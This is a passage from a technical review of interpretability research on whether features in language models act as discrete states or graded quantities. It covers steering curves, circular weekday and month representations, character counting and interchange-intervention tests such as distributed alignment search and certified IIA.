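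Averaging over inputs can hide steps, because other activations may move the cutoff from one input to the next, as with the two summed units discussed earlier. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between 1 and 4, the average response rises in a straight line even though the response on each input is a single step. Plotting a separate curve for each input is safer.

Probabilities cause the opposite mistake by making a graded effect look like a switch. If a feature raises the log-odds of an answer from −6 to 6 in equal steps of 3, the probability goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a more general result for a simplified language model. They steer the model by adding a multiple of the difference between its average activations with and without a concept. Every logit changes in proportion to the multiple,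 but the probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve.

The probability of a single word can rise and then fall as a feature gets stronger. Take three words whose logits start at 0, 0 and −4 and grow by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of strength. The probability of the middle word is 50% at strength 0, 79% at 2, 50% again at 4 and 12% at 6. It falls because the third word's logit grows faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words behave this way in their model, and they checked their predictions on eleven language models. A hump in a probability curve is therefore not evidence that the feature has separate "medium" and "strong" states.

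### Response curves for single features

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) measured how behaviour changes with the strength of individual features. One feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B is most active on disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding 500 units of the feature's vector replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000 units, the disclaimers were gone. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 units of a similar feature's vector produced coherent text in which the model spoke as a collective "we".

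Another Qwen feature had a steadily increasing or decreasing effect. A third had an effect that seemed to rise and then fall, but broken text caused this pattern. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. The text had already started to degenerate by the time steering changed its style. Standard detectors, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed much of this damage.

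These curves extend far beyond the features' natural range. The activation vector in Qwen had an average length of about 1,577, so adding 1,000 units of a single feature adds a vector more than 60% as long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also added the feature at every token, including those where it would have been off. The philosopher's voice shows that a label based on a feature's natural activity can fail at extreme strengths, but it isn't evidence against a two-state description of the feature's ordinary activity.

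Steps scaled to a feature's own variation are more relevant. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered features up and down by 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations. The effect had the predicted sign in 753, 739 and 712 of 756 cases. Graded and stepped responses would both give this result. The measure combines the upward and downward steering, so it can't show whether a feature has an effect in only one direction.

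### Weekdays and months on a circle

For some variables, a single strength isn't the natural thing to vary. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar vectors and looked at the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's activations for the seven days lay in order around a circle, and another's did the same for the twelve months. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day d has the coordinates

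(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

If each coordinate counts as on when it is positive and off otherwise, there are only four joint states for seven days. With Monday as day 0, Monday shares a state with Sunday, Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with Saturday. Telling the days in each pair apart therefore requires the coordinates' actual values.

To find out whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" There are 49 such questions for weekdays and 144 for months.

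| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate. For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to locate the circle in the activations at the day or month token. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation at that token with the one from a prompt about the other day.

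The effect also appeared when the plane came directly from the sparse autoencoder instead of a trained probe. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit exceeded the original answer's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 with the probe's. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes in layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane, but the original answer led by 0.03 with the probe's. The probe had probably picked up something specific to layer 8.

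In another experiment, they moved the activation to points at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the top answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If so, the distance from the centre, which resembles a feature's strength, can vary without changing the day. But the top answer can only change in steps, so it doesn't show whether the network's response changes gradually between two days.

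### Seven states or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues found no ordinary activations that fell between neighbouring days. But when they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its activation in Mistral shifted towards the previous or next day, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added causal evidence for continuity. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation along this curve in small steps from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distances between days along the curve correlated at 0.99 with the distances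 between the model's outputs, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

However, layer 28 is close to the output, so few layers remain after it to turn a gradual change into a step. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment in layer 2 of the same model. There, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", but the steps also appeared with the earlier study's questions.

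Gupta and colleagues also measured the effect of a tiny push on a late layer. For pushes along the ring, the effect was larger at points between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. For pushes in all directions combined, the factors were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The states are therefore far from perfectly flat, and a description with seven states is an approximation even in the models with the clearest steps.

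The steps could arise because the names of the days are discrete outputs. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names from the output distribution, the pattern became weaker but didn't disappear.

They then looked for what the space between days might represent. Times of day shifted the activations along the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases about the weather or mood caused similar shifts. In prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring, in a direction associated with early or late times, changed it by one to two hours.

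Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. When a prompt gave two possible days, the activation usually stayed in the direction of one of them but moved towards the centre. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43 as the prompt went from certainty to an even split. Strength therefore varies within a single day's state. Gupta and colleagues didn't intervene on this variation, so it is unclear whether the model uses it. If it does, an abstraction with only seven states would lose information about the model's certainty.

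For early layers, the evidence favours seven approximate states over a continuous ring. But Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because they take only seven values.

### Adding months in base 10

The circle also has a smaller role in the arithmetic than one might expect. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than turning August's position on the circle by six months.

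The main evidence comes from transferring activations between tasks. Around layer 18, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the answer to a sum such as 6 + 8 and inserted it into a question about months. The model then often answered February. On month questions, these transfers produced the expected answer about as reliably as the model answers ordinary questions. Transfers in the other direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September. A variable with twelve states, one per month, would therefore be too coarse for this layer.

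The sum itself is spread over several circles. A circle with period T places the number n at the angle 360° × n/T, and Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Four of them place 14 and 15 as follows:

| Period | Angle for 14 | Angle for 15 | Gap between neighbours | Positions for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 2 |
| 5 | 288° | 0° | 72° | 5 |
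| 10 | 144° | 180° | 36° | 10 |
| 100 | 50.4° | 54° | 3.6° | 100 |

For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 is a binary variable that encodes whether the number is odd or even, and the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit. The circle with period 100 is closer to a continuous scale. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which would explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

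Feucht and colleagues traced most of the layer's addition to 28 neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The finer scale thus gives the approximate answer, and the binary variable helps distinguish the correct answer from its neighbours.

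Within each period, the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points to the answer. The arrow's direction depends on how strongly each neuron is active. For example, if two contributions are at right angles and equally strong, the arrow lies 45° from each. If one is twice as strong as the other, the arrow lies about 27° from the stronger one. Both neurons are on in both cases, so their on/off states don't determine the direction.

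The study therefore supports both discrete and graded variables. The sum behaves like a discrete variable with many values, and some of the circles carry digit-like information, but the neurons compute positions on the circles with graded activations. There is no evidence that the model adds digits column by column and carries a one. Feucht and colleagues moved the positions only to those of whole numbers, so their results don't show what the model would do with 14.5. To change the answers this way, they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, so strength mattered as well as angle.

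### Counting characters in a line

Character counts have many more values than weekdays, and their order matters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

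Ten features represented the number of characters in the current line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for features further along the line. For most counts, two features were active together, and their relative strengths gave the position. Suppose two features peak at 45 and 55. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 could then mean 47, and strengths of 0.2 and 0.8 could mean 53. Both features are on in both cases, so a binary description would not distinguish 47 from 53.

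Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gave a twisting curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The ten features approximately trace this curve, with slight kinks near each feature's vector. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features in open models whose activity also rises and falls with position in the line, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

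The curve affects the model's behaviour. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters out of a limit of 50, and the next word needed ten, including its space and full stop. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line. Removing those dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where a new line was the right prediction.

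A single dimension could also represent the count, and a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985. But keeping 150 neighbouring values apart in one dimension would require very large activations at the far end. A curve in several dimensions separates them without such large activations, and it can also be rotated. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger. These heads then respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, and the model distinguishes the two cases by combining that head's output with the outputs of heads that peak at different distances.

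Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features are easier to discover automatically, but explaining the calculation with them requires many separate pieces and interactions, a burden they call a "complexity tax".

### How many states are enough?

One reading of these results is that a quantity like the character count needs a continuous variable, because the network uses the order of its values and the distances between them. The other is that enough discrete states can approximate any such quantity arbitrarily closely. Both can be true, but the discrete description may need many states, and it is no longer possible to tell from their names alone which states are neighbours.

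If we divide the range of a count from 0 to 80 into n equal bins and use the middle of each bin for every count in it, the largest error is 40/n, so halving the error takes twice as many bins. The last two columns apply this to a line that has 71 characters and a limit of 80, which leaves room for nine more.

| Bins | Width of each bin | Largest error | Estimate for 71 | Estimated room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
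| 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 5 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 8.5 |

If the next word needs seven characters, it fits. The description with eight bins wrongly predicts a new line, while the one with two bins is right by luck. At 78 characters, the description with two bins is wrong because its estimate is still 20 characters left. The description with 80 bins gets both cases right. A state for each of the 81 whole-number counts would remove the error entirely, but it would hardly simplify anything.

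Equal bins waste states on the start of the line, where every word fits. For a seven-character word and a limit of 80, two states give an exact description if the cutoff lies between 73 and 74. Covering every word length from 1 to 15 takes 15 cutoffs and therefore 16 states. This reduction in states depends on a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150, and the cutoffs change with the width.

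The network's precision also limits how many states are useful. Probes trained on the activations after layer 1 had a typical error of about five characters, which is as large as the worst error with eight bins. Much finer bins may therefore separate counts that the early layers don't reliably distinguish, although later layers represent the count more precisely.

Losing the order of the states becomes a problem when the network combines two quantities. If the line width and the character count are numbers, subtracting the count from the width gives the room left on the line. If each has eight unordered states instead, a table with 64 entries has to replace the subtraction, and with 80 states each, the table needs 6,400. Numbering the bins in order makes subtraction possible again, but the states are then coarse numbers, and with eight bins each, the errors in the two quantities can add up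 to ten characters.

Coarse states also leave some interventions undefined. If a researcher adds three characters to the represented count, a description with bins of width ten can't predict the new state from the old one. Counts in the last three-tenths of a bin move to the next bin, and the others stay in the same bin. The prediction requires the position within the bin, which the discrete description omits.

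## Testing discrete hypotheses with interchange interventions

The experiments on strength started with a feature and tested how many states it needs. Researchers can also start with the states, by writing down an algorithm whose variables, such as "the price is above the lower limit", take only a few values, and then looking for a part of the network that behaves like each variable. The hypothesis is discrete, but the network's activations stay continuous, and each swap copies them without rounding.

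### From an algorithm to a score

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues wrote an algorithm as a causal model, searched for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and tested each alignment with interchange interventions. They aligned each variable with all the activations that a given layer produces at a given word. But a variable may instead lie along a direction across many units that also carry other variables. In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions.

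Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use DAS in the following form. The researcher picks a layer with n activations and decides how many directions, k, the variable may occupy. The directions are the rows of a k × n matrix R. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so R amounts to a rotation of the activations followed by a choice of k of the new coordinates. If h_b is the list of activations on the base input and h_s the list on the source input, the swap produces

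h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

R h_b and R h_s are the k coordinates on the base and source inputs, and Rᵀ converts their difference back into activation space. The part of the activation perpendicular to the k directions keeps its value from the base input.

For example, in the two-unit network from the beginning, the units are 0.05 and 0.50 on the base (0, 1), and 0.50 and 0.55 on the source (1, 1). We take k = 1 and the direction (1, 1)/√2, which measures the sum of the units. The sum is 0.55 on the base and 1.05 on the source, so the swap adds half the difference, 0.25, to each unit. The new activations are 0.30 and 0.75, which sum to 1.05, as on the source, and the network outputs true.

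All 16 swaps along this direction agree with the hypothesis that it holds the variable "both inputs are true", although swaps of the single units failed. But this variable is just the network's output, so the hypothesis doesn't explain how the network combines a and b, although it is correct.

In a large network, nobody knows the right direction beforehand, so DAS starts with arbitrary directions and runs the swap on many pairs of inputs. After each swap, it adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's output and the causal model's prediction. The network's weights don't change. The researcher then computes the IIA, preferably on pairs that DAS did not train on.

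A rotation is far less flexible than the non-linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, but it still leaves the researcher some freedom. A Boolean variable needs only one bit, but Pîslar and colleagues give each variable up to 256 directions, which can carry far more.

### Logical relations in BERT

Geiger and colleagues tested their method on natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used artificial sentences with many quantifiers, negations and modifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". An algorithm had labelled the sentence pairs by working up a tree, finding the logical relation first between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences. Each variable in the tree is discrete because it records one of a few possible relations.

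"Some baker eats bread" entails "some person eats bread" because every baker is a person. Reversing the relation between the two subjects, so that the first noun is the broader one, changes the algorithm's answer to "neither", since some person eating bread doesn't imply that some baker does. If a network stores this relation somewhere, copying in the activations there from a sentence pair with the reverse relation should also change the network's answer to "neither".

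A classifier based on BERT got 88% of the test examples right, while an older type of recurrent network got 46%. To test whether something like the tree explains BERT's success, Geiger and colleagues ran the swaps on all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, which made a million swaps for each variable and location. The sets of examples on which every swap worked were much smaller for the recurrent network than for BERT. The best location in BERT for the relation between the two sentences' objects was in the fourth layer, at the adjective describing the first sentence's object.

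Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to read the relation from the activations. The probes could read it at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. So at most of the locations where the relation was readable, it did not affect the answer in the way the tree requires.

The scoring makes BERT's success look somewhat stronger than it was. A set counted if the swap should change the answer for at least one pair, so most swaps in a large set could be ones that should leave the answer unchanged. Each test also covers only one variable, so BERT may pass for the object relation and for the verb relation on different sets of examples, which wouldn't show that it combines the two as the tree does.

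### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn how many directions a variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked Alpaca whether an amount of money lies within a price range. One candidate algorithm uses two Boolean variables, "the amount is at least the lower limit" and "the amount is at most the upper limit", and outputs yes if both are true. Another computes how far the amount is from the middle of the range and compares this distance with half the range's width.

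Both algorithms always give the right answer, so only interventions can tell them apart. Suppose the amount is $3 in both inputs, and the range is $2 to $5 in the base and $2 to $9 in the source. Under the first algorithm, replacing the base's lower-limit variable with the source's should leave the answer at yes, because $3 is above the lower limit in both. The rival algorithm instead uses the amount's distance from the middle of the range, which is $0.50 in the base and $2.50 in the source. It predicts that the swap will change the answer to no, because $2.50 is more than half the width of the base range, which is $1.50.

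The algorithm with two Boolean variables matched Alpaca's responses to swaps better than the other algorithms tested, and the alignment held when the inputs and instructions changed. This is among the best-known results in favour of a discrete description of a language model. However, the result only compares algorithms, and the best of those tested may still be inexact.

### When no single algorithm fits

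An intermediate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose that the network may be in different stages of a computation on different inputs, so that each of several causal models is right for some inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs) and used DAS to look for seven variables in each layer: the three separate numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total. DAS found each separate number with high accuracy up to layer 4. By layer 11, it found only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second, but only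 the total fitted these layers well. The total scored perfectly in every layer, as the answer did in the two-unit network, and for the same reason its score doesn't show which steps the model uses to compute it.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each. Inputs that no informative model fits are assigned to the trivial model, which contains only the answer. Pîslar and colleagues then measure the IIA and the share of inputs covered by an informative model. Assigning every input to the trivial model would yield an IIA of 100% and a coverage of zero.

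To form the groups, they run every swap for every causal model. For each model, they rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed. They then add inputs to a group from the top down as long as the group's IIA stays at the required level. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat.

In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not at 80%. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates expressions such as NOT (X AND NOT Y). With a required IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one set of combinations covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. It joined a variable for whether X has a NOT in front of it to one based on De Morgan's laws, which allow an outer NOT to be moved inside the brackets.

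The 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because a subspace that does nothing could reach it. Take the causal model whose variable is the value of X. In 32 of the 64 inputs, the other side of the expression settles the answer, since "false AND anything" is false and "true OR anything" is true. Under the causal model, swapping X therefore never changes the answer on these inputs, so a swap with no effect passes every test there. A second causal model can add 16 of the other 32 inputs, those on which its own variable has the same value, for a total of 48, or 75%. Over all pairs of inputs, a swap with no effect would also have an IIA of about 75%, so requiring an IIA of 80% is a very weak test. A subspace that does nothing couldn't reach the 88%. The adding task is also much more demanding, because a swap of the first number that has no effect matches the prediction only 10% of the time.

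The procedure also groups inputs using the same swaps that determine the score, so each group consists of the inputs on which a causal model happened to work, and may not mark a distinct stage of computation. Suppose the subspace for the first number carries only 80% of that number's effect on every input, and the network rounds the total. Changing the number from 2 to 3 adds 0.8, which rounds to the correct 1. Changing it from 2 to 9 adds 5.6, which rounds to 6 instead of 7. The procedure would group inputs with similar first numbers, although the network performs the same computation on every input. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 moves between the stages gradually, so a sharp division of the inputs may be another discrete approximation of something continuous.

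### Variation that the swaps average over

An amount ten cents above the lower limit and one five dollars above it both count as "above the lower limit," but Alpaca's activations may differ between the two. A swap copies whichever value the source had. Suppose swaps always work when the source's amount is at least a dollar from the limit, but only half the time when it is closer. If one source in ten is that close, the IIA is 95%, and all the failures come from sources near the limit, where the exact distance matters.

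An IIA of 100% over every possible pair would rule this out for the final answer, because any two sources in the same state would then have the same effect on every base. Even that result would cover only activations that some input produces. With a lower score, the researcher has to examine the individual results behind the average, for example by keeping the base fixed and comparing sources that share a state but differ in how far they are from the limit.

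The score depends just as much on which inputs the researcher pairs. On pairs in which the prediction stays the same, a swap scores well mainly by changing nothing, as in the Boolean task. Reporting IIA separately for pairs in which the prediction changes would remove most of this problem.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

DAS looks for any direction along which swaps have the predicted effect, and that direction need not be one the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Three units are enough to show it. Let the network receive a number x and compute

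h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 2h2 + h3

The network always outputs x, computed through h3 alone. The output does not depend on h1. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is zero on every input.

Next, we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The swap adds 2, half the difference in h1, to both h1 and h2. This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The hypothesis "this direction holds x" predicts this output, and its prediction would be correct for every pair of inputs. But h3, which normally carries x, has not changed. The output changed because the swap used the difference in h1, which does not affect the output, to activate h2, which is otherwise inactive.

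Makelov and colleagues report the same phenomenon in language models, in a task about which of two people receives an object and in recalling facts. They don't reject subspace swaps altogether, and for the first task they also present a successful case, in which earlier work on the model's circuit had indicated where to look.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

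Despite this reply, the three-unit example still shows that an intervention can achieve perfect IIA through the wrong pathway. How often this happens in practice is still disputed. A researcher can check a particular direction by separating the part that later layers read from the part they ignore. In the example, swapping only h2 does nothing, because h2 is zero in both the base and the source. The full swap also produced an activation of 2 in a unit that is normally always 0, so comparing swapped activations with their normal range would also have revealed the problem.

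### Abstractions taken from the network itself

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids misleading learned directions by making the network sparser and treating the smaller network as the abstraction, so there is no direction to learn. The method keeps some of a layer's units and replaces the others with constants or with weighted sums of the units it keeps. The next layer can absorb a constant into its biases. For example, if a removed unit is fixed at 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, adding 6 to the next unit's bias has the same effect. The abstraction map reads off the values of the remaining units.

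To decide which units to remove, the main version of the method gives each one the score

variance of its activation × squared length of its outgoing weights

A unit with variance 4 and a squared weight length of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with variance 0.1 and a squared weight length of 1 scores 0.1. The method removes the first unit because its variation hardly affects the output, even though it varies much more. The score includes the outgoing weights, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of ReLU activations. When Asiaee rescaled the units of an image classifier without changing its function, this score selected exactly the same half of the units as before. The half selected by variance alone overlapped with its earlier selection about as much as two random halves would.

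A second result connects the size of the disturbance to IIA. Let D be the average squared difference between the two networks' output scores after the same swap, and suppose the original network's top answer always leads the next by at least γ. Then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

For example, if the lead is at least 4 and D = 0.4, the IIA is at least 90%. If some swaps leave the top two answers almost tied, γ is close to zero and the formula gives no useful lower bound on the IIA.

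Asiaee measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by swapping each remaining unit with probability one half, making the same swap in the original network, and comparing the classes the two networks predicted.

| Task | Units kept | Accuracy without swaps | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 384 of 512 | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 of 512 | 98.0% | 78.2% |
| Boolean formula | 32 of 64 | 100.0% | 92.7% |
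| Boolean formula | 16 of 64 | 98.7% | 81.4% |

Shrinking the digit network from 384 units to 256 hardly changes its accuracy but lowers the IIA by 17 percentage points. The two abstractions would look equally good to someone who compared only their outputs. On CIFAR-10's object photographs, the IIA was 86% with three quarters of the units, 68% with half and 48% with a quarter. Choosing the units at random gave 72%, 54% and 38%, so choosing them by score helps, but at these sizes the reduced networks are still poor substitutes under intervention.

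The measurements support a weaker claim than Asiaee's suggestion that the method recovers the structure of the Boolean formula, (x1 AND x2) XOR (x3 OR x4). The formula has two intermediate variables with two states each, while the reduced network has 16 or 32 units with continuous activations. Even randomly chosen units reached an IIA of 79% with 32 units and 71% with 16. Sparsification reduces the number of variables but not the number of states per variable. A researcher who wants a discrete abstraction would still have to divide the remaining activations into states and test whether the values in each state are interchangeable.

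### How certain is a measured IIA?

Researchers who estimate the IIA from a sample of swaps often watch the score as it comes in. If they stop when it looks good, the usual error margins are too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that they first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then report an interval that remains valid however often they check the score.

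When the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most ε with 95% confidence if

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most five percentage points requires 738 swaps, and keeping it to one point requires about 18,400. Intervals that allow repeated checking are wider when they use the same kind of bound, but Asiaee uses a betting method that needs fewer swaps. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each swap at odds that would be fair if the true IIA were only 90%. If the true IIA is 90%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the researcher can reject 90% if the stake reaches 20. The method limits bets so that each agreement multiplies the stake by at most 1.05. At that limit, 62 agreements in a row are enough to reject 90%.

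Asiaee tried this on a digit classifier after several methods had reduced its 512-unit layer to 256 units. The last two columns show how many swaps were needed to certify an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 90% when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped.

| How the units were reduced | IIA, half of units swapped | IIA, a tenth swapped | Swaps needed, standard bound | Swaps needed, betting |
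|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units with weighted sums | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The same abstraction is almost perfect under mild swaps and wrong about a third of the time under severe ones. When half the units were swapped, none of the reduced networks could be certified at 90%. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore means almost nothing without a description of the swaps. Under mild swaps, even networks reduced by removing random units could be certified, so certification doesn't show that the variables were well chosen.

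Researchers can also use the method to tell whether one abstraction is better than another. With half the units swapped, merging beat random removal by about three percentage points. The standard bound had an uncertainty of nearly seven points, too much to rank them, while betting reduced it to under two. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee measured how much of a behaviour returns when an experimenter restores a small circuit. All the circuits could be certified at 90% after 102 to 118 runs.

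Asiaee says explicitly that this solves an estimation problem. It makes the average reliable, but the average can still hide a state where the hypothesis fails, and the swaps may still work through the wrong pathway. For a discrete hypothesis, a researcher could match the claim more closely by replacing each activation with another from the same state, instead of swapping between arbitrary inputs, and certifying how rarely the answer changes.

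### Searching for the swaps that matter

Random swaps are also an inefficient way to choose between algorithms that mostly agree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidate models that fit the observed data. They find the smallest intervention on which two candidates disagree, try it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They stop when no permitted intervention distinguishes the remaining candidates. If a correct model was among the original candidates, every remaining one matches the network on all permitted interventions, up to a chosen tolerance, which is a stronger guarantee than high average agreement.

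Their test images contained three coloured digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, the left if it is small (0 to 4) and the right if it is large, and the network must classify the selected digit as small or large. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' outputs differed from the correct answer under the digit-size rule on 26% of the edits, because they had learned to use the colours. It would have been hard to reveal this with swaps between unedited images, because colour always matched size in them.

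In their main experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with one internal unit per digit and asked how each unit depends on colour and shape. With small edits to the images, their procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The candidates included a correct model for 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on these images ended with a correct certificate. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

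They also built networks that choose left or right through a route that bypasses the unit for the first digit. In every candidate, this unit determines the choice, so all the candidates gave the same prediction for changing it, and the procedure never tested that change. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit directly and edits as large as replacing a digit, 97% of the runs ended with an invalid certificate. Twenty additional interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

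Discrete hypotheses, such as the two Boolean variables for Alpaca's price limits, also assume that an activation's exact position within its state makes no difference. Comparing these hypotheses with each other can't test that assumption, however many swaps a researcher runs, because they all share it. Testing it requires varying an activation within one state, as the experiments on strength do.
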